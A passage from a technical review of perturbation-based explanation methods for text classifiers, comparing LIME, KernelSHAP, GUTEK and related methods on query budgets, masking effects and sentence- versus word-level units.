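By this measure, finding five words is about 12 times as demanding as finding one sentence, and the answer is also more detailed. The last row describes five words of five letters each, found letter by letter. This takes 154.5 bits only because any set of 25 letters could be the answer. If the explainer were given the word boundaries and searched only for whole words, the same answer would take 28.5 bits. The set of possible answers therefore matters as much as the unit removed. Karakaya and Ercetin leave grouped explanations of this kind to future work.

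Scoring everything costs more. If each score takes four bits, five sentences need 20 bits, 138 words need 552 and 750 characters need 3,000.

### How firm the limit is

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on artificial data with 12 units, of which 2 mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes 6.0 bits. An exhaustive search over all pairs switched abruptly from failure to success at about the number of queries the theory predicts. The Lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which fits all 12 scores at once, needed the most. Exhaustive search is impractical for text, because it would have to compare 388 million sets to find 5 of 138 words.

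They present the Lasso as LIME's approach and least squares as KernelSHAP's, but the current software nearly reverses this. According to the packages' documentation, LIME by default fits all units and then reports the ten with the largest weights, while KernelSHAP, since SHAP version 0.47.0, by default selects ten features with a Lasso-type method. KernelSHAP may therefore now be the one with the advantage of looking for a sparse answer.

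For a real classifier, these lower bounds on the number of queries may be too high or much too low. Most text classifiers return the same score every time they read the same text, so there is no random noise, and the Gaussian noise stands for whatever the additive formula misses, mainly interactions. Karakaya and Ercetin note that this assumption gives a pessimistic estimate of capacity. Underestimating capacity overstates the number of queries required, and an explainer that models interactions instead of treating them as noise might need fewer. The bounds can also be much too low, because $C_{\max}$ is calculated as if every query were as informative as the best one, and it includes information about the size of the scores as well as about which units matter. The bounds are more useful for comparing units than for choosing how many queries to run.

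An image experiment with 300 queries shows the effect of finer units more directly. Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into segments and used an artificial model whose output was the total brightness of the face, plus noise, so the correct explanation was the face. With far fewer than 150 segments, the recovered explanation correlated well with the correct one. The correlation fell as the number of segments approached 150, half the number of queries, and collapsed near 300.

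This is good evidence that a fixed budget limits how fine the units can be, but weaker evidence for the entropy formula. For an explainer that has to find exactly five segments, going from 150 to 300 segments adds only about 5 bits, from 29.1 to 34.2. The real increase was larger, because the face covers more segments as they shrink. But the explainer in this experiment fitted a separate score for every segment. Fitting 300 unknowns to 300 noisy outputs is unreliable however few segments matter, so counting unknowns predicts the collapse as well as the entropy formula does.

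Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that a tokenizer that cuts text too finely could cause the same failure in TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt. They extrapolate this from images and artificial data, and ran no experiment on text.

### What more queries cannot fix

In another simulation, Karakaya and Ercetin removed the noise and added interactions between pairs of units. With fewer queries than units, both regression methods kept making errors even when the interactions were moderately weak. Some of these errors may arise because the simulation counts only units that have an effect on their own as correct. If masks keep each unit half the time, a linear fit gives each unit half the weight of every pair it belongs to, just as the Shapley value does. A high score for a unit that matters only through its pairs may therefore be justified but still count as an error.

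Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found a similar limit on a real text classifier. They explained the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, using words as units. For a review of $d$ words, they used $\alpha d\log_2 d$ queries with $\alpha$ from 2 to 8, which is 4,096 to 16,384 queries for 256 words. They measured how well each surrogate predicted the classifier's output on 1,000 new masked texts. The linear surrogate stopped improving as the number of queries grew, while their own surrogate, which includes interactions, kept improving.

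However many queries are used, a list of single-word scores leaves an error that only interactions between words can remove. In "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang and colleagues, "never" and "fails" each look negative, but together they express praise.

Finding the interactions takes fewer queries than the table of weights has entries, because most weights are close to zero. With 100 words there are about 79 million possible groups of up to five, and SPEX needs around 20,000 queries to search them. It arranges the masks using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover a message from a damaged transmission, so that the pattern of outputs reveals which groups matter. If the number of important interactions stays the same, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of words, so 1,000 words take about 1.5 times as many queries as 100.

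ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally accurate surrogates. Butler and colleagues observed in film reviews and image captions that when a large group of units matters, the slightly smaller groups within it usually matter too. ProxySPEX relies on this pattern, which decision trees learn well. It fits trees to the classifier's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the surrogate's accuracy on film reviews.

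These results support the view that the size of the neighbourhood is rarely the real obstacle, but they depend on there being few interactions. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when there are many. Using sentences as units does not always remove the problem. ProxySPEX also beat a linear surrogate on questions about sets of 64 to 128 sentences, where the answer often depends on several sentences together.

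### Default budgets

LIME uses 5,000 altered texts by default, regardless of text length. KernelSHAP's default is $2M + 2048$, where $M$ is the number of units. The table shows what these defaults mean for the SQuAD passage and for the clinical trial reports in ERASER's Evidence Inference dataset, which average 4,761 tokens. In the table, each occurrence of a word is a separate unit. LIME usually removes all occurrences of a word together, which would leave fewer units and give it somewhat more queries per unit.

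| Units | Number | LIME, queries per unit | KernelSHAP, total queries | KernelSHAP, queries per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, SQuAD passage | 5 | 1,000 | 2,058 | 412 |
| Words, SQuAD passage | 138 | 36 | 2,324 | 17 |
| Characters, SQuAD passage | 750 | 7 | 3,548 | 5 |
| Tokens, trial report | 4,761 | 1 | 11,570 | 2 |

When the units are sentences in a short passage, both defaults are far too large. Five sentences have only 32 masks, so LIME would run the same few texts repeatedly. KernelSHAP's budget covers every mask for up to 11 sentences, and the SHAP library tries all masks of a given size when the budget allows. The scores are then exact Shapley values, except that with 11 sentences the default selection of ten features would drop one.

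Both default query counts are reasonable for word-level explanations of a passage this long. KernelSHAP's 2,324 queries cover all 276 texts that keep only one word or remove only one, leaving 2,048 for other combinations. Both defaults exceed the 10 queries per feature that gave small errors in Musco and Witter's experiments, though interactions between features may be stronger in text.

Characters fall below that level, and ELI5's documentation warns that explanations based on characters and their positions may need more than its default of 5,000 samples. The kidney-stone example needed ten times as many for a reasonable fit. The trial reports pose a bigger problem, because LIME would have barely one query per token. A user can increase the number of queries, choose larger units or explain only part of the text. A simple check is to repeat the explanation with a different random sample,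 since large changes in the scores mean that there were too few queries.

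## What happens when removal produces unnatural text

Running more queries improves an explanation only if the classifier's outputs on altered texts reveal something about its decision on the original. Removing random words often leaves text that nobody would write, and a classifier may respond to it quite differently than to natural text. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but reverses its answer when the text has no verb. It labels "The food was nice." as positive but "The food nice." as negative.

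Suppose this classifier scores positive text 1, negative text −1 and neutral text 0. "The food was" and "The food" are both neutral. If we calculate the Shapley values as we did for "not good", "was" gets 1 and "nice" gets 0. The classifier's output on ordinary sentences depends on words like "nice", but the explanation attributes the whole score to the verb. Removing whole sentences would avoid the problem, because the remaining sentences would keep their verbs.

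### Measuring the shift

Rychener and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how far removal moves a text away from ordinary text. Both use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model such as BERT represents a text and from which a classifier usually computes its answer. In the first experiment, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either a random sentence or the same number of random words. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the altered embeddings $P$ and the original embeddings $Q$:

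$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\bigl[\lVert x-y\rVert\bigr].$$

Each $\pi$ is a way of matching altered embeddings to original ones, so $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the embeddings would have to move to turn one set into the other. It was 8.6 after word removal and 4.1 after sentence removal. The comparison is fair because both methods remove the same number of words. But Rychener and colleagues give no distance between two sets of unaltered passages, so we can't tell whether 4.1 is small.

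In the second experiment, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) classified passages as altered or original using only the embeddings. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The other texts in the table are product reviews, newspaper articles and Reddit posts.

| Language model | Wikipedia, 5 words removed | Wikipedia, 1 sentence removed | Other texts, 5 words removed | Other texts, 1 sentence removed |
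|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.56–0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.60–0.61 |

Sentences in the Wikipedia passages average about 27 words, so removing one sentence takes out roughly five times as much text as removing five words, yet the sentence's removal is harder to detect. ELECTRA's high scores for word removal are unsurprising, because it was originally trained to spot words that another model had replaced.

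RoBERTa's embeddings also reveal missing sentences fairly often. Rychener and colleagues leave this for later work, but it matters for their benchmark, QUACKIE, because one of its two classifiers is a RoBERTa model. LIME removes about half of the distinct words on average, so the test with five words probably understates the shift LIME causes.

The main weakness of both experiments is that they measure a change in the embeddings, not a loss of accuracy. The embeddings come from general-purpose models that had not been trained on any classification task. The change might have no effect on a classifier built on them.

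### From a shift to wrong answers

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured the loss of accuracy directly by training BERT classifiers on three tasks and testing them on altered texts.

| Test texts | SST (film reviews) | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, accuracy in percent | 87.8 | 90.9 | 69.1 |
| One token deleted, points lost | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced using BERT, points lost | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
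| LIME's altered texts, points lost | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting a single token does little harm, but LIME's altered texts cause many more errors. Some of these errors would occur even if the classifier handled broken text perfectly, because the missing words include evidence. Pham and colleagues also trained five classifiers on film-review sentences with a random 30% of the words deleted, and tested them on sentences altered in the same way. They averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for classifiers trained and tested on full sentences. Accuracy fell by 7 points even though these classifiers had learned from broken text, and LIME usually removes more than 30% of the words. Lost evidence may therefore explain a large part of LIME's 16.4-point drop.

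Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, replaced every token with a mask token, which leaves a classifier with no information except the length of the text. RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary training then did worse than they would have by always choosing the most common class. Lost evidence can't explain this result, because a classifier needs no evidence from the text to choose that class every time. SHAP often uses a fully masked text as its baseline, so its scores can depend on how the classifier responds to an input that its training didn't prepare it for.

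### Deleting, masking and blanking

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing tokens from a text. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test texts. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

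The two best removal methods were the mask token and the attention mask, which makes the network ignore a position. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points, depending on the classifier and dataset. On film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa, and replacing each token's embedding with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT.

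BERT and RoBERTa handle mask tokens relatively well because their original training included them. But Madsen and colleagues point out that this training usually masked only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and that the model may lose its ability to handle mask tokens when it is fine-tuned for classification. LIME and SHAP often hide much more than 15% of the tokens.

Later language models often weren't trained with a mask token, so researchers have to choose a substitute. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) selects a dedicated token for each model and describes this kind of replacement as standard for text. A poor substitute can badly distort the results. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random text passages from models that handle text, images, audio and video. Replacing every token with the same average embedding reduced the probability of each output token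 by a typical factor of 5.5 (1.70 nats per token), compared with 1.03 (0.03 nats) for blank tokens. The larger drop was the same whichever passage was hidden, so it measures the damage done by the replacement, not the importance of the passage.

### Replacing words using a language model

Another remedy is to fill each gap with words that plausibly fit. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.979, which falls to 0.890 if a padding token replaces the second comma. The comma would therefore get a sizeable importance score, although most natural replacements hardly change the output.

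Their method, input marginalization, asks BERT how likely each word $w$ is in the gap and averages the classifier's outputs accordingly:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\; p(w \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$ and $y$ is the class. The token's score compares this average with the output on the original text. Kim and colleagues report that words tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. In a deletion-style test that replaced the highest-ranked words using BERT, their method had an area under the probability curve of 0.497, against 0.528 for padding tokens (lower is better).

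Pham and colleagues reproduced this advantage but traced it to the test, the same bias that Ju and colleagues found. When the test deleted words instead of replacing them, simple deletion did best, with an area of 0.424 against 0.473 for input marginalization (lower is better).

To avoid the bias, Pham and colleagues deleted or replaced each explainer's highest-ranked words throughout the dataset and trained new classifiers on the result. A better explainer should cause a larger loss of accuracy. Explanations based on deletion were significantly better in one of six comparisons and not significantly different in the other five. They also agreed better with human rationales on all three tasks, most clearly on MultiRC (an F1 of 0.232 against 0.093).

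Input marginalization has a more basic problem with predictable words. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 when "hot" is present and 0 when any other word replaces it. The average weighted by BERT's probabilities is still about 0.9497, so "hot" appears to have almost no influence even though the classifier depends on it completely. BERT's first guess matched the missing word 49% to 65% of the time on the three datasets, so predictable words are common. This problem may also explain part of the result for neutral words, since many of them are easy to predict.

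When several words are removed at once, replacement can also give credit to a word the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "Francisco" is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a language model always restores the missing word in "San Francisco" if the other word remains, but never restores either word if both are removed. The Shapley values for "San" and "Francisco" are then 0 and 1 with deletion, but 0.5 each with replacement.

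Realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered texts. This version did slightly but consistently better in the tests that retrained the classifier, but agreed slightly less with human rationales (an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568). *LIME-LLM* (2026) fills the gaps with a large language model under controlled instructions, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than random perturbation or unrestricted rewriting. Greater plausibility is not evidence of greater faithfulness, though, and the fluent text still depends on the probabilities that the gap-filling model assigns to words.

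*Noiser* (2025) adds small amounts of noise to the embeddings instead of removing tokens, and measures how much noise can be added to each token before the prediction changes. This keeps the input close to the original, but the method requires access to the embeddings, so it isn't model-agnostic.

### Training the classifier on masked text

A developer can train the classifier on altered texts instead of making those texts more natural. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text, with the same label but with most of its tokens removed at random. This reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

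Madsen and colleagues masked tokens in half of each training batch, varying the share of masked tokens from 0% to 100%. Across 16 datasets, they found no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. On the retrained classifiers, explainers that mask tokens scored better for faithfulness than explainers based on gradients, but the faithfulness test also masks tokens, which favours the masking explainers. They did not compare the retrained classifiers with ordinary ones because they considered the test invalid for ordinary classifiers. Their method doesn't transfer directly to language models that predict the next word.

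Training on masked text can change the explanations a lot. With LIME, comprehensiveness fell by 28% to 35% on four of the datasets that Hase and colleagues tested, including a drop from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ. They take such differences as a sign that unfamiliar text had inflated the original scores. That is probably part of the reason, but the retrained classifiers may also use different evidence. Training a classifier to answer from a small part of a text rewards it for using every available clue, so removing a few clues matters less.

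The main drawback of retraining is that the result describes a new classifier. Retraining therefore works for someone who is building a classifier, but it can't explain one that is already in use. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues accept testing a different classifier when they evaluate explainers in *F-Fidelity* (2024). They train a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs, and in the test they never remove more of an input than they masked in training. They report that without such precautions, deletion tests sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth.

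Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that this test shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model as deployed.

### Tests on newer language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, and measured how much of the original score remained. Their win rate is how often the explanation preserved more of the score than a random selection of the same size. This comparison helps correct for the damage to the text, because the random selections are damaged in the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*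 (2026) makes a related adjustment for how much information each explainer's scores leave in the text.

The table gives win rates in percent for explanations based on attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

In 5 of 28 such comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. Most gaps were much smaller than the largest one, and the median on short texts was 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty describe replacement as closer to ordinary text than deletion, but in their own example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an". The experiment therefore compares two kinds of unnatural text, and it can't show which result is right when the two methods disagree.

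Mask-like tokens did much worse than deletion for GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, where the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with unknown-word or padding tokens. However, GPT-2 is a weak classifier. In a separate test of different prompts, its accuracy on the same task ranged from 52% to 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) found much closer agreement between removal methods on arithmetic word problems. It compared deleting a word with suppressing the model's stored representation of the word while leaving its position intact. The two methods selected the same word as most influential in 90.3% of questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. This fits the results of Pham and colleagues, because each test removed only one word, whereas Basu and Chakraborty altered 80% of the tokens.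 The method of removal seems to matter much more when a large part of the text is missing, as in many of LIME's and SHAP's altered texts.

Unlike ordinary classifiers, language models can also refuse to answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural inputs may cause this. The score for the original answer could then drop sharply because of the refusal, regardless of what the removed words contributed.

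### When the response to odd text matters

A classifier's response to odd text is still part of its behaviour. Hase and colleagues concede that when a single trained classifier's confidence drops, the change in the words is unambiguously the cause. A classifier that handled the altered text normally would be a different classifier. On this view, the explanation of "The food was nice." is correct and exposes a real fault in the classifier.

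Their objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a classifier has learned from its data. Suppose BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an explainer replaces each word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on BERT's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. That output depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights, so the explainer could give "nice" different scores for two classifiers that learned the same thing about it.

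A classifier's response to unnatural text matters when the classifier will receive such text in use. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that deployed language models usually receive inputs with typing errors or errors from text-recognition software. Someone trying to evade a spam filter may also delete words deliberately, and a developer would want to know whether this works. Even then, the test should use alterations that are likely to occur, such as garbled words in a scanned letter, and not the removal of a random half of the letter's vocabulary, which scanning rarely causes.

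*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for tables of numbers. It compares Shapley values that ignore correlations between features, and so rely on impossible combinations, with ones that respect those correlations. For loan applicants, ignoring correlations was better for identifying changes that would lower the risk predicted by the bank's model. Respecting them was better for finding which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, because the aim was to learn about the genes rather than a particular model. But Shapley values that respect correlations can give credit to features the model doesn't use, as in the "San Francisco" example.

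Most users of LIME and SHAP want to know why an ordinary text received its label. For them, the classifier's outputs on unnatural text are useful only to the extent that they predict its outputs on ordinary text. If the explainer ranks different words as important when it masks words instead of deleting them, at least one of the two explanations poorly reflects how the classifier treats ordinary text.

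## Sentence units against word units in experiments

Removing whole sentences takes fewer queries than removing words and usually leaves more natural text, so we would expect sentence-level explanations to be more faithful. On QUACKIE, they score far higher than word-level LIME and SHAP. In other experiments, they were more repeatable, and people did slightly better with them. But most of these comparisons changed something else along with the unit, which could explain much of the apparent advantage.

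### GUTEK

*Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) introduced the explainer GUTEK (Generating Understandable Text Explanations based on Key segments). It is an early version of their paper on granularity.

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Run the classifier on altered texts, starting with those that lose the fewest sentences: first every text with one sentence missing, then every text with two missing, and so on until the query budget runs out.
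3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from the mask, with the same weight for every altered text. The coefficients are the sentence scores.

GUTEK does without LIME's closeness weights because its altered texts are already close to the original.

If the original text counts as one of the queries, ten queries on a five-sentence passage cover the full text, all five single removals and four of the ten possible pairs. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever sentence 3 is present and 0 otherwise. The regression then gives sentence 3 a score of 1 and the others 0. Now suppose that sentences 2 and 3 both state the answer, so the output falls only when both are missing. GUTEK can detect this only if that pair is one of the four it tries. With 100 queries it can use all 32 masks, and each of the two sentences gets a score of 0.5. (An unweighted regression on all masks gives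 exactly the Banzhaf values.)

The table shows the percentage of passages in which each explainer gave the answer sentence the highest score. For LIME and saliency, a sentence's score is the sum of the scores of its words or tokens.

| Explainer | Unit scored | Queries | SQuAD 2.0, Classif | SQuAD 2.0, QA | NYT, QA | Reddit, QA | Amazon, QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Word | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 | 41.98 | 35.34 | 35.27 |
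| LIME | Word | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 | 73.50 | 69.02 | 67.58 |
| Saliency | Token | – | 74.74 | 91.12 | 88.46 | 85.26 | 85.91 |
| GUTEK | Sentence | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 | 88.04 | 76.86 | 78.95 |
| GUTEK | Sentence | 100 | 91.38 | 90.53 | 91.84 | 86.98 | 86.14 |

With ten queries each, GUTEK finds the answer sentence more than twice as often as LIME. Rychener and colleagues conclude that sentence-based explanations better represent the model's reasoning, and they suggest this is because the search space is smaller and the altered texts are more natural.

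They also wanted small changes to the text to be more frequent than large ones, so GUTEK starts with the fewest removals. This order probably matters less on short passages. With 100 queries, GUTEK uses every mask of a passage with up to six sentences, including those that remove almost all the text, and its score on Classif still went up.

### Units that match the answer key

GUTEK scores sentences directly, and QUACKIE's answer key also uses sentences, while LIME's sentence scores are sums of word scores. As the spam filter example showed, summing alone can change which sentence ranks first, so part of LIME's deficit may come from this mismatch.

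GUTEK matches the test in its deletion method as well as its unit. Rychener and colleagues checked the key by deleting the answer sentence, and GUTEK deletes every sentence in turn. For a passage of nine sentences, its ten queries are the full text and the nine single removals, and the regression returns the nine drops in output. If deleting the answer sentence changes the prediction and deleting any other sentence does not, GUTEK is almost certain to pass.

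This isn't fully circular, because the dataset's record of where the answer is doesn't rely on deletion experiments. GUTEK could have failed, and with ten queries it did fail on 11% of Classif's cases. But the result mainly shows that GUTEK is good at measuring the effect of removing a whole sentence. That effect may not be the best description of how the classifier reached its decision.

Saliency is a useful check because it never removes a sentence. On QA, it scores 91.12 on SQuAD 2.0, slightly above GUTEK, and it beats GUTEK with ten queries on all five test sets. An explainer can therefore do very well on this benchmark with token scores. On Classif, though, saliency is about 14 points behind. Classif's outputs are nearly always 0 or 1, and a probability so close to 1 barely responds to small input changes, so a gradient may have little to measure.

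Too few queries explains some of LIME's deficit, but probably not all of it, since LIME was still behind with 1,000 queries, or about seven per word.

An easy further experiment would be to run LIME on sentences and GUTEK on words, with the same budgets. This would help show whether GUTEK scores higher because it explains the classifier better or because its units match those of the ground truth. If sentence-level LIME also scored close to 90, GUTEK's choice of masks and its regression would account for little of its high score.

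The more important experiment needs a test that favours neither unit. People could rewrite passages so that the answer disappears but the sentence stays, for example by changing "Water from the River Lode drove its two wheels" to "Water from a nearby stream drove its two wheels". Other rewrites would change an equal number of words elsewhere. The better explanation would more often predict which rewrites change the classifier's output. Neither explainer makes such edits, so neither starts with an advantage, and the rewritten passages are natural text. Planting a cue word in a long document would serve a similar purpose if explanations had to identify both the sentence and the word.

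### Stability across classifiers

Zafar and colleagues compared sentence and word units without ground-truth explanations. They used two tests from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) to check whether explanations stay the same when they should and change when they should.

The first test trains a classifier twice with different random starting weights in the layers added on top of the pretrained language model. If the two versions make the same predictions, their explanations should be similar. The second test compares the trained classifier with an "untrained" one, whose added layers have random weights. Their explanations should differ. Both tests measure the overlap between the top 25% of units in the two explanations as intersection over union.

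Token-level explanations did poorly in the earlier paper. Averaged over four datasets and four language models, the overlap for plain saliency was 68% between the two trained classifiers and 69% between the trained and the untrained one. Integrated gradients were only a little better, at 56% and 50%. SHAP was the exception, at 65% and 29%. The earlier paper suggests that redundancy is one cause, because when many words in a review praise the film, several short lists of words are equally good evidence.

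In the later paper, Zafar and colleagues used film reviews from IMDB (10 sentences on average), medical abstracts (8 sentences) and Wikipedia articles that are either promotional or neutral in tone (117 sentences). They tested four language models on each dataset, giving 12 cases. They used SHAP to explain 1,000 texts per dataset and computed both direct and indirect (summed) sentence scores.

The table shows the median overlap for sentences minus that for tokens, in percentage points, as a range over the four models. A positive number means sentences did better in the first test and in repeated runs, but a negative number means they did better in the second test.

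| Comparison | Sentence scores | IMDB | Medical | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained classifiers | Direct | 5 to 22 | 9 to 17 | −25 to −4 |
| Two trained classifiers | Summed | −3 to 17 | −5 to 15 | −12 to 5 |
| Trained and untrained | Direct | −17 to 14 | −17 to 2 | −44 to −6 |
| Trained and untrained | Summed | −12 to 13 | −10 to 4 | −12 to −3 |
| Repeated runs, same classifier | Direct | 62 to 67 | 25 to 65 | 12 to 36 |
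| Repeated runs, same classifier | Summed | −5 to 0 | −2 to 13 | −17 to 8 |

With direct scores, sentences were more robust than tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the first test and 10 of 12 on the second. The four exceptions on the first test were the Wikipedia cases, where tokens did better with every model.

### Why top-25% overlap treats the units differently

The overlap measure behaves very differently with a few sentences than with hundreds of tokens. Suppose two explainers rank the units at random, and the measure compares the top quarter of each ranking. With five sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, after rounding, while with 200 tokens it is 50 tokens.

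| Random rankings | 5 sentences | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the top 25% | 1 | 50 |
| Mean overlap | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median overlap | 0 | 0.14 |
| Texts with no overlap | 80% | practically none |
| Texts with identical lists | 20% | practically none |

We expect 12.5 of the 50 tokens to be shared, which gives an overlap of 12.5/87.5 = 0.14. For sentences, the overlap can only be 0 or 1.

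On the second test, which rewards low overlap, random scores would therefore give a median difference of −14 points in favour of sentences. This probably explains part of the real result. In the earlier paper, SHAP's token-level overlap between a trained and an untrained BERT on IMDB was 15%, about the level expected by chance. Zafar and colleagues report a difference of −17 points for sentences in the same setting, but the token overlap could hardly have been lower.

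In the first test, higher overlap is better, and the overlap measure favors sentences when explanations mostly agree. Suppose that two classifiers share 80% of their top units, whether tokens or sentences. For tokens, 40 of 50 are shared, so the overlap is 40/60 = 0.67. For sentences, the top sentence is the same in 80% of texts, so the median overlap is 1. Sentences appear to be 33 points more robust, although the explanations agree equally well. For BERT on IMDB, the top sentences were identical in 53% of reviews, while the top tokens were never identical, partly because two lists of dozens of tokens hardly ever match exactly.

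With more sentences the distortion shrinks. For 20 sentences, random rankings have a median overlap of 0.11, close to the figure for tokens. It fits this account that the advantage on the first test disappears on the Wikipedia articles, which have by far the most sentences. Another likely reason is that a promotional tone runs through many sentences, so their scores are close together and small differences decide the ranking. But the measure can't explain everything. On the second test, sentences did better on Wikipedia with all four models, by as much as 44 points. (One of the "untrained" Wikipedia classifiers happened to be right 94% of the time, which makes it a poor example of a classifier that has learned nothing.)

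Comparing direct with summed scores avoids most of this problem, because both rank the same sentences and have the same chance levels. Summed scores also beat tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the first test and 10 of 12 on the second. On IMDB with BERT, direct scores beat tokens by 20 points on the first test, and summed scores beat them by 17. Most of the measured gain there therefore comes from reporting fewer, larger units, whichever units the explainer removed. Direct scores did better than summed ones with RoBERTa on reviews and abstracts, but worse in all four Wikipedia cases.

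For integrated gradients, whose sentence scores are always sums, sentences were mostly more robust than tokens on the first test but less robust in 10 of 12 cases on the second.

### Repeating the same explanation

SHAP samples its masks at random, so a second run on the same text can give different scores. Zafar and colleagues ran each explanation ten times and measured the overlap between runs. Direct sentence scores were more repeatable than token scores in all 12 trained settings, usually by more than 60 points on reviews and abstracts.

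This result is expected from the query counts. SHAP's default number of queries covers every mask of a ten-sentence review, so the scores can vary little between runs, but it covers almost none of the masks of a 300-token review. The measure exaggerates the gap for the reason given above, but sentence units still have a practical benefit. A user who repeats a sentence-level explanation of a short text will usually see the same answer, for about the same computing time as a word-level explanation.

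Summing token scores within each sentence doesn't bring this benefit. In 8 of the 12 trained settings, the summed scores varied more between runs than the token scores did. An explainer therefore has to remove whole sentences to produce a repeatable sentence-level explanation.

Repeatability is not faithfulness, however. An explainer that always chose the first sentence would be perfectly repeatable.

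### What people do with the highlights

Zafar and colleagues also recruited people through Toloka, a paid crowdsourcing site, to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each participant judged 50 texts with either no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights came from explanations of a BERT classifier and covered 10% of the text, whether words or sentences were highlighted. If a sentence was longer than that, they highlighted only the first part.

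| Highlights | IMDB, accuracy | IMDB, minutes for 50 texts | IMDB, people | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, minutes for 50 texts | Wikipedia, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 35 | 15 | 0.62 | 38 | 12 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 35 | 13 | 0.61 | 52 | 12 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 | 15 | 0.65 | 34 | 15 |

People were four points more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted tokens on both tasks. But on the film reviews, they did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when the task is hard.

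The paper's tests do not support its claim that sentence-based explanations are significantly better for people. With three pairs of conditions to compare, the corrected threshold for significance was 0.017. The difference between tokens and sentences was not significant on either IMDB (p = 0.03) or Wikipedia (p = 0.10). The overall difference among the three conditions was significant on IMDB (p = 0.001), probably because token highlights made people less accurate than no highlights did. It was not significant on Wikipedia (p = 0.19).

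The evidence is even weaker than these p-values imply. The tests treat all 1,950 to 2,150 judgements per task as independent, but the judgements came from only about 40 people, so one careless participant can add 50 poor answers to a condition. The time difference on Wikipedia is large, at 52 minutes against 34, but it could be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 27 and 19 minutes and the groups had only 12 and 15 participants.

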